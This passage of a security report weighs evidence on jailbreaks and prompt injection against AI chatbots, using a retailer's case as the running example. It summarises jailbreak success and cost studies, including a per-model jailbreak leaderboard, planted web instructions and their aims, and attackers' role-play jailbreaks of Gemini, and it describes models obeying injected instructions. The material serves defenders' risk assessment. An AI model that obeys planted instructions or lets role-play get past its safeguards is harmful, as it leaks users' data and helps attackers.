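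Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the reported success rate. If an attack really works at rate a, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes but wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, the reported rate will on average be ta + f(1 − a). If an attack really works 1 percent of the time, and the judge recognises 90 percent of successes and wrongly accepts 5 percent of failures, the reported rate would be about 5.9 percent, and most of the reported successes would be errors. Such errors are therefore a particular problem in tests of well-defended systems, where real successes are rare.

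Missed successes distort high success rates more than low ones. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the leaderboard's automatic judge. The judge had wrongly accepted 2.3 percent of the failures and missed 23.6 percent of the successes. In biology, it had missed a third of the successes. If it missed a third for every biology jailbreak, one that worked on every request would score only about 67 percent, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, because ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The finding for the better-defended companies looks firmer, because when the staff checked 200 random attempts on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they ended up with no successes that the judge had missed.

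The choice of test requests can inflate an attack success rate, because some of the requests may be acceptable for a model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 supposedly forbidden requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they thought there was only one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by answering.

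The retailer can check whether an attack worked more easily than someone who studies dangerous chemistry can. It can test an injection on a copy of its chatbot with invented customers, then check the log to see whether the chatbot sent their records to a stranger.

### Whether the output was useful

An answer can comply with a request and still be worthless. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to measure how much an answer would help. The third judge in the comparison above followed its instructions. A refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is (s) and from 1 to 5 on how convincing it is (c). The score is (s + c − 2) / 8, which runs from 0 to 1. An answer with s = 4 and c = 2 scores 0.5, just short of a success in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

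A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right but only 45 percent when jailbroken, the tax is 50 percent.

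The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, varied widely between jailbreaks. One that rewrites requests cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92 percent, while another that fills the prompt with examples reduced accuracy very little. A high success rate did not predict a small loss. Two jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99 percent of the time, but accuracy in those tests fell by up to 26 percent. Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

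This protection has largely gone for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with questions from five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when allowed to think for as long as possible.

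The difference between the two studies may come from the jailbreaks. In the later study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and stronger models were better at decoding it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Performance still fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent task the average loss was 40 percent. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, and their results support that advice for question answering.

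None of these studies measures capability gain, which also depends on what the attacker could find without the model.

### What the attack cost

An attacker cares less about the number of tries than about what they cost. If an attack works 2 percent of the time, an attacker needs 50 tries on average for one success. That comes to $5 at 10 cents a try and $1,000 at $20 a try. Both attacks have the same success rate, but only the first is worth using to get a $50 refund.

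Timm and colleagues compared the four models on their leaderboard by the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they calculated by dividing their spending on each model by the number they found for it. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. They tried each one on a few requests and moved only those that did well to larger tests, the last of which used 72 requests per field. An experienced attacker on the team also put together 500 combinations by hand.

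| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated minimum about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated minimum about $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini probably understate the price of a single jailbreak, because some of the successful combinations were close variations on each other. After adjusting for this and including the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, the team estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. For an attacker who tested every combination in full instead of screening them first, the estimates rose to as much as $954 for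 Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order whatever the team assumed, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

The $14,200 is an estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists among the combinations. If none of n tries succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. FAR.AI calculated the minimum spend from that upper limit, so the figure depends on how much testing the team did. Nobody has shown that either model breaks at that price. The figure also covers only fixed prompts, not attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against strong defences.

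All of these prices are usage fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and exclude the work of building it. FAR.AI also overstated its own results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where it wrote that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The full results contain no universal jailbreak of that model in biology, and $58 is the average price of one that works in at least one field.

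The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to break them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work, reported that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar increase, roughly 40-fold, in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

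The times varied with the company and the request. Davies estimated about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'. Biological misuse took about five hours, and other harmful content about ten minutes. He attributed this gap to companies investing in protection against a few kinds of misuse. A model can therefore look very secure in its developer's documentation while users quickly get it to write something offensive.

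At an assumed $150 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,050, far less than $14,200. The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different models and from tests more than six months apart. They also apply to different kinds of attacker, since the institute's experts could learn from each failure and FAR.AI's random search could not. The team has to decide which kind of attacker it expects before it compares the cost of an attack with what a thief could earn from the retailer's customer file.

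### Why researchers favour the attacker

Researchers often have a good reason to use unrealistically strong attackers, because a defence that survives them should also survive weaker ones. A defence that has survived only weak attacks may fail against a stronger one, as most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked did. A single successful attack can also be valuable without a success rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues accept, because it proves that a failure is possible.

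The reply justifies generous tests of defences, but it doesn't turn the resulting success rates into forecasts. If the retailer's chatbot withstands thousands of emails from someone who knows its exact instructions, the team can reasonably move on to something else. If it fails, the team still has to work out how much of that help a real thief would have. (How real attackers work is a separate question.)

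A test can also favor the attacker in some ways and the defender in others. FAR.AI assumed an attacker with a ready-made toolkit, but it ruled out adaptive attacks and ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, which usually makes models harder to jailbreak. So "worst case" in a paper may mean the worst case for only one of the factors that affect the success rate.

### A checklist for one paper

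The retailer's team can look for the answers to these questions before it spends four hours on a finding:

- Could an outsider get the same access to our chatbot? If the attack needs the model's parameters, has anyone shown that it carries over to closed models?
- Did the researchers attack a deployed product with its filters and tools, and which version was it?
- Is the success rate for one try or for many, and how well does simply repeating the request work?
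- Who or what judged success, and did people check how often the judge was wrong in each direction?
- Did the attacker end up with something useful, such as correct instructions or real records?
- How much money and expert time did the attack take, and how many attempts would we have had a chance to notice?

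## How often published attacks are used against real systems

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. The retailer's team also has to estimate how often anyone will try, since an injection that works 87 percent of the time does no harm if nobody sends it. Researchers have measured how often attackers try for only a few kinds of attack on AI. The best figures come from two searches of the public web for planted instructions. Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies' reports of misuse they have caught.

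### What a base rate needs

The statement "criminals use prompt injection" is true even if only one criminal has used it once. Calculating a base rate requires choosing a population, a period, a definition of use and a way to detect it.

Suppose the retailer got 50,000 emails between January and March, and its staff found five that contained instructions for the chatbot, or one attempt per 10,000 emails. If the chatbot obeyed one of the five, there was one success per 50,000 emails. If the same person sent all five, the retailer had one attacker in three months. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily mistake it for another. The count also depends on how staff look for attempts. If they had read only the emails that led to a complaint, they might have found none.

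For ordinary software, the CVE list catalogs known flaws, so analysts can work out what share of them attackers exploit. AI agents have no comparable list. Web pages come closer, because Common Crawl, the public archive that both searches used, collects billions of them every month.

### Planted instructions on web pages

Khodayari's team took about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, containing 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running an AI detector over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and then reviewed the matches, partly in groups of similar cases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI system. The rest were harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The real instructions were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in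 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 15,387 injections, which includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team searched these for the same phrases, so almost every result contained an injection and there is no count of clean pages for comparison. The extra searches raised the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042. Dividing 2,042 by the 24.8 million hosts in the archive would give a rate seven times too high.

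Site operators placed 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. More than half of these were in headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Outsiders placed about a fifth of the injections, with 18 percent in material they publish on a platform, such as job postings, and about 2 percent in comments and other user posts. But a site operator can add the same text to every page at once, and the average operator in the data had done so on 42 pages. The outsiders' share was 37 percent when counted by host.

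Most of the injected text was also old. The team looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93 percent already contained an injection, as did 66 percent of those with a copy from a year before. So although one page in 124,000 had an injection in October 2025, people were adding new ones at a much lower rate.

### What the instructions were for

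Khodayari's team sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. One injection could have several aims, so the counts for each aim add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI system's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
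| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

The team classed disruption as offensive, but much of it was probably self-defence. There were only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have had both disruptive text and text meant to protect content. The typical disruptive instruction told the AI system to produce random numbers or endless repetition, which would make the page useless to a company collecting text without permission.

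Attempts at theft were very rare. Nine of the 13 were requests for the instructions the AI system's operator had given it, and four were for other secrets. Another 157 injections were meant to make the system run a damaging command, such as deleting a database. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents, so they are the cases closest to the retailer's problem. Together they make up at most 1.1 percent of the total.

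The injections also varied little. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and one template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the data. Some of those hosts' operators may have copied it from each other or installed the same software, so all 1,018 uses could have originated with one person.

### How often AI systems obeyed

To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari's team chose 100 with different wording and had 13 models summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The team read every answer and counted a trial as a success if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

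The injections succeeded in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. Models followed the planted instructions 3.9 percent of the time when the team stripped the page down to plain text, compared with 1.1 percent when they could see its code. The code often shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, which may help models detect the injection. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8 percent. The commercial models, whose developers don't publish their size, followed the instructions in 5 of 800 trials and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials overall, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

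Some trials failed for reasons unrelated to security. With the longest format, which included everything the server had sent, about 26 percent of trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Excluding all trials with errors raises the overall success rate only slightly, to 1.8 percent.

These figures give a crude estimate of the danger from ordinary browsing. An agent that read a million pages at random would find about eight that contained injections. If it obeyed 1.6 percent of the time, it would follow about one planted instruction for every eight million pages, and that instruction would probably be harmless, such as switching to German. The estimate is crude because agents don't choose pages at random and the team tested each wording once, however common it was. The trials also went no further than producing a summary. An agent with permission to send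 email might be more or less likely to obey.

The 1.6 percent is far below the more than 90 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached with adapted attacks, partly because most of the text on web pages is fixed and general. The low rate therefore reflects the attacks people were making in late 2025, and is weak evidence of how well an agent would withstand a thief who had copied a good attack from a paper. The retailer should also check whether its software strips the formatting from incoming email before the chatbot reads it. If it does, the plain-text results are the relevant ones.

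### Change since 2025

Google published a similar study in April 2026, based on several monthly editions of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were false positives, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles. Published findings can therefore inflate a careless count of attacks, because a phrase search also matches articles that quote an injection.

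The real injections included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, but the example Google gave was a site owner's experiment. Others contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

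Security researchers published several working ways to get data out of AI assistants in 2025, but Google found no significant number of similarly advanced attacks in its study. Its researchers concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale. This is the most direct evidence available that published attacks differ from the attacks in use. However, Google started its search from popular phrases, which works well for finding crude injections but often misses subtle ones, so some of the difference may come from the method.

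Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. Google didn't publish the counts, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the increase. It could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a few sites had copied the same text onto many pages.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. This doesn't establish whether criminals have used the tools, or how often.

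### An injection from a cloud company

Whether an incident counts as use of an attack can depend on how "use" is defined, as a case from December 2026 shows. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer in China whose queries began to fail while he was using Alibaba Cloud's official tool. Some queries returned a long English text addressed to his AI agent, with requests for his login name and internet address, the agent's current task, the instructions it was following and the tools it could use.

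Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, described this as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer sent nothing back. There was no evidence that any other agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud didn't say whether it had received any data.

This was exploitation in the wild, because the company aimed the text at real users and wasn't running a test. It counts as an attempted attack, but there are no grounds to count it as a theft. Neither web search could have found the text, because it appeared only in replies to requests that carried the tool's exact identifying string. It became public because one developer investigated his failed queries and wrote about them on a forum.

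### Attackers who use AI and attackers who target it

AI companies can see misuse that never appears on a web page. Their reports often combine attacks on AI systems with the use of AI as a tool for attacking others, for example to write malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) separates the two. The retailer's chatbot faces attacks on AI systems, but attackers can also use AI to write better emails to the retailer's staff.

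A jailbreak can be both an attack on a model and a step in using it to attack something else, because a hacker may have to defeat the model's safeguards first. But many hackers don't need a jailbreak. According to the group, attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Models will answer many such questions without being jailbroken, so misuse cases can't be used to count jailbreaks.

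The jailbreaks the group describes were simple. Hackers it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and used made-up scenarios to get help finding flaws in devices such as routers. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, gives Gemini a harmless role, then prompts it to work out where to tap on the victim's screen. Javier Rando thinks researchers should stop writing papers about this kind of role-play scenario. The group doesn't report how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

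Attackers also put a lot of work into getting access. Some used software that automatically registers accounts and immediately cancels them, and others pooled many accounts behind a single connection. These methods let them avoid charges and continue after a ban. For these attackers, safeguards such as account checks and usage limits seem to have been at least as much of an obstacle as the model's refusals.

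The group wrote that hackers made no breakthrough against the core security of leading AI models in early 2026 and instead attacked the software around them. Some distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have tampered with several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from different companies. The attackers stole passwords and access keys and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. If the retailer's chatbot used a compromised version of LiteLLM, they could have stolen its keys without sending it an email.

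The lack of a breakthrough doesn't mean the models were hard to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues later found universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of about $278. Attackers may not have needed anything better than a simple role, or they may have used better jailbreaks that Google didn't notice.

An appendix lists 12 techniques from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue that the group saw attackers use. They include jailbreaking and compromising AI software, and most of the others are ways of getting access to AI models or using them. The list contains no data poisoning, adversarial examples or indirect prompt injection, all of which researchers have studied heavily. These omissions also suggest that published attacks differ from those in use, but the group's evidence is limited to activity on Gemini, its own research and the break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response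 company. A retailer probably wouldn't have called Mandiant if its chatbot had quietly leaked a few records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers without permission). Only distillation targets the AI system itself. CyberScoop reported that the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits.

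Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some attackers can do, but to calculate a rate, readers would need Anthropic to publish how many accounts it examined, how many it found misusing Claude and how many of those used a jailbreak. Except in one distillation case, none of the misuse involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is reassuring, but the cases alone don't show whether those models have better safeguards or whether fewer people had used them.

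### Earlier evidence from phishing and spam

The suspicion that real attackers don't use researchers' methods is older than chatbots. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined it for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed to make a model err. A gradient, calculated from the model's parameters, shows how to change the input.

An initial search of the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, returned two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

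The researchers then studied phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. A security company gave them access to the records of an AI system that recognises such pages from screenshots. The system analysed hundreds of thousands of screenshots in July 2022. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of those related to the 40 most imitated websites, and it passed these to human analysts. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

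In all 100 cases, simple tricks could explain the system's uncertainty. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Some had left the name out. The researchers couldn't rule out that someone had calculated one of these changes, but they saw no reason for a criminal to do so when blurring a logo works.

The study's sample contained only pages that the system was uncertain about. A good enough adversarial example would have made the system confident that the page was harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks were absent.

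A second case study, about spam on Facebook, helps explain why attackers might have little use for such methods. The company first checked whether a program was posting, whether the account was fake or stolen, and whether it behaved like an ordinary user's. It examined the content last, and that is the step most research papers attack. Blocked spammers usually couldn't tell which of the four checks had caught them. Someone who could disguise a picture perfectly would still have needed a convincing account.

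Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on AI attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Experiments used images in 63 percent of the papers, while only 5 percent of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real AI system. The difference between published and actual attacks in those years is fairly well documented, at least in the areas where these researchers could look. The same difference may not hold for language models, because a criminal can copy a jailbreak from a web page, whereas calculating an adversarial example takes mathematical skill and special software.

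### Why the rates may be wrong

The counts could be too low because most records are private. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and nobody outside the retailer can search its inbox. A public site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send everyone else a clean version. Khodayari's team calls its result a lower bound. The team searched only text, so it would have missed instructions inside images, and it would also have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording or many other languages.

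If a search returns M matches, a share v of them are real, and the search finds a share s of all injections, the true number of injections is Mv/s. Khodayari's team had 27,860 matches, of which 43 percent were real. If they found half of all the injections in the archive, there were about 24,000. If they found a tenth, there were about 120,000, which at the same number per page would still affect only one page in 12,000. This calculation isn't possible for email, but it shows that injections were rare on public pages in October 2025, even if the search missed most of them.

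Attacks can also go unreported because victims don't notice them. If a chatbot forwards a customer's record to a stranger, the transfer appears in the log as one more sent message, and the customer may never find out. Ransomware is much harder to overlook, so a comparison of reported incidents will make this kind of data theft look less common than it is.

For its 2026 list of risks from language models, the non-profit foundation OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and could sort 6,639 of them, according to the security company ReversingLabs. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had used these records alone, although practitioners ranked it first. OWASP argues that security teams block most injections, so few successful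 ones reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk".

OWASP's explanation may be right, but the records would look the same if hardly anyone was attempting attacks. Logs of blocked attempts could settle the question if companies published them. Thousands of serious attempts would make OWASP's explanation much stronger. The 7,714 records also aren't a reliable count of attacks, because vulnerability databases list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them.

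Other errors make attacks look more common than they are. A planted instruction is only an attempt, and about 98 percent of attempts failed in tests by Khodayari's team. A headline about 15,000 prompt injections "in the wild" could lead readers to think 15,000 systems were compromised, but the data don't show that any were. The total also includes experiments by curious site owners. A count of attempts can help defenders estimate how often someone will test a safeguard, but it can't replace a count of losses.

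### When nobody has found a case

Suppose the retailer's team reads 10,000 randomly chosen emails from the past year and finds no injections. The true rate could be zero, or low enough that the sample missed every injection. A short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

If a share p of all emails contains an injection, the chance that n random emails contain none is (1 − p)^n. The usual method is to find the p for which this chance is 5 percent:

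(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and FAR.AI used the same upper limit on p for its minimum costs. If the true rate were above the limit, a sample this size would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no cases.

The retailer's limit is 3 in 10,000, so if it receives 200,000 emails a year, up to 60 of them could contain an injection. A team that had read only 100 emails would have learned very little, because its limit would be 3 percent, or 6,000 emails a year.

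In the phishing study, even if none of the 100 suspicious pages was made with a gradient calculation, up to 3 percent of similar pages could have been. The researchers had also dismissed about 4,500 other screenshots as nothing like adversarial examples. Counting all 4,600 lowers the limit to about 0.07 percent, but that is a share of all the pages that made the system uncertain. Neither figure covers the pages that fooled it completely.

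The rule also works for periods of time. A company with no incidents in one year can rule out only rates above about three a year, so a clean record is poor evidence that its chatbot is safe. If 300 similar retailers shared their records and none had had an incident, the limit would fall to about one incident per hundred retailers a year. This assumes that incidents happen independently. A criminal with a new tool might attack all 300 in the same week, and the retailers could not have predicted this from last year's records.

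The rule also assumes the team recognises every injection it reads. If it recognises only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(ns). The retailer can estimate s by having a colleague add 50 harmless test injections to the emails under review. If the reviewers catch 40, s is about 0.8, and the limit rises from 60 emails a year to 75. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of injections of a kind they have never seen, so 75 is still likely too low.

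## Whether defenders' attention follows publication

For years, the evidence suggested that most defenders took little notice of research on attacking AI. People who worry about the large number of attack papers often assume instead that defenders work on whatever researchers publish. If they do, the odd mix of published attacks also shapes what companies test and fix.

### Surveys before ChatGPT

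Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and only five had working knowledge of the subject. One analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware and described attacks on machine learning as "futuristic". Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

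The interviewees' concerns didn't match the focus of research either. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples (also called evasion). Yet most research on attacks concerned adversarial examples, as Appel (2025) notes in a literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. The interviewees were choosing from a list of known attacks, though, so research may still have influenced which options they were given.

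Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which predates the survey on attackers' access, by asking 139 practitioners about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. The answers contained 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of other security problems such as access control, and 52 of concerns about data, many of them vague. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model theft once.

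The survey also found that organisations with more protective measures tended to have had someone get around their AI before, to expect an attack in the coming year, or to have more experience with AI. This suggests that experience influences defence more than reading does, although only five participants described a past case that clearly involved an attack on machine learning. Practitioners who knew more about such attacks were also more worried about them. Reading papers may have made them worry, or they may have read more because they were already worried.

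Some practitioners had good reasons for ignoring an attack. The reason they gave most often for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners thought about the security of whole workflows, while most researchers studied single models. The practitioners' view is more useful for the retailer, whose biggest problem is a chatbot that can send email. However, the same practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats, and Appel warns that such confusion can lead people to trust ordinary security measures too much.

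### Surveys from 2026

Security leaders now give AI much more attention. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that security leaders felt least prepared for threats to AI systems. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Kitson, 2026) described a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which about 85 percent of security chiefs called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years.

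Security spending has followed publication. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found that AI was the main driver of new security spending, as Jones (2026) reported in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*. Jones described growth in overall security spending as modest, while Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, called it flat. Either way, most teams can't pay for AI work out of a fast-growing budget.

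None of this shows that defenders' attention follows publication. "AI spending" in a security budget can include tools that use AI to catch ordinary malware, and "safe use" can mean stopping staff from pasting confidential files into a chatbot. Agents with access to email and company data multiplied over the same years as attack papers, so the timing doesn't show whether defenders were responding to the papers.

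*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Next came features built in by AI and cloud providers, then controls the organisations had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security. Published attacks have therefore probably not led most teams to buy specialised defences. But a team could still use its ordinary tools against whichever attack it had read about last, and the survey's ranking wouldn't show this.

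### Ranked lists

The OWASP foundation publishes the best-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and ranked prompt injection first in 2026 despite few recorded incidents. Developers and security teams are meant to use the list to set priorities, so companies could easily end up planning around the research community's interests.

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. If so, few of the people who chose those risks could have relied on experience of real attacks, and published demonstrations were one of the few sources they had.

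In 2026, OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and incident records one-quarter. Its project leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the vote. The choice of weights can determine which risk ranks higher. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 100 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, while misinformation (confident but wrong output) scores 30 and 90. Prompt injection ranks higher with OWASP's weights, by 77.5 to 45, but misinformation ranks higher with equal weights, by 60 to 55.

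According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident records. It ended up seventh on the list. Most attack papers don't cover errors a model makes without an attacker, so the low vote fits the idea that publications steer attention. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a security team's job is to think about attackers.

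The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition of its list in 48 hours. Downloads don't show that anyone changed their plans, but at least one course has included the list in its teaching. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course whose security section introduces the vulnerabilities on OWASP's list and has students attack test applications. Those students may take the list's priorities into their first jobs.

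The list also feeds back into research. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) mentions prompt injection's first place in the 2025 edition as background. Researchers can cite a ranking that practitioners may have based partly on research, although a citation doesn't prove that the ranking prompted the study.

An undated poll suggests that some readers set their own priorities. Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* asked 169 people which entries in an older edition worried them most. Only 13 percent chose prompt injection, while 40 percent chose insecure output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). The percentages are rough because participants volunteered and could choose more than one entry, but the gap is large.

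### Test sets

Researchers' own tests follow publications closely, largely because they are built from published attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* turned jailbreak papers into 30 attacks that run in a single test program. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from a fixed library of this kind and studies which attack to try next when the number of attempts is limited. Better scheduling can't make such a test include an attack that nobody has published.

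*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) gives the fullest argument that this is harmful. It was published by MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Maple and Tapwal also worked on the test of 36 versions of one attack. They and their colleagues argue that widely publicised styles, such as role-play, dominate collections of jailbreaks, while less visible methods, such as encoding a request, get too little testing. A model that resists the familiar styles can then get a score that overstates its robustness.

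Suppose a model resists 95 percent of role-play jailbreaks but only 50 percent of encoded ones. It would resist 86 percent of the prompts on a test with 80 role-play prompts and 20 encoded ones, but only 72.5 percent on a test split evenly between the two. A company that switched from the even split to the 80/20 split could report a 13.5-point improvement without changing the model.

Maple and colleagues propose sorting jailbreaks into four families by how they work, sampling from every family and reporting results for each. Readers would then see the 95 and the 50 separately, which would fix the problem in the example. They cite earlier reviews for the claim that publicised styles dominate and did not count the prompts in existing test sets themselves, so the size of the imbalance is unknown.

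A balanced test also doesn't predict how often real attackers will use each method. If criminals used role-play in nine out of ten attempts, the model above would resist 90.5 percent of their attempts, and the lopsided test would estimate that rate better than the balanced one. This is plausible, since the jailbreaks that Google's threat researchers described mostly used simple roles and made-up scenarios. But a persistent attacker would switch to encoding after role-play failed, so the team still needs to know that the model resists only 50 percent of encoding attacks.

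The proposed benchmark also draws mainly on published material. Its designers searched academic databases and online collections of attacks, and prioritized attacks with features such as a clear threat model, reusable code and measured success. An attack can have all of these features even if no real attacker has used it. The benchmark leaves out indirect prompt injection, so the retailer would learn little about malicious emails even from a perfect score.

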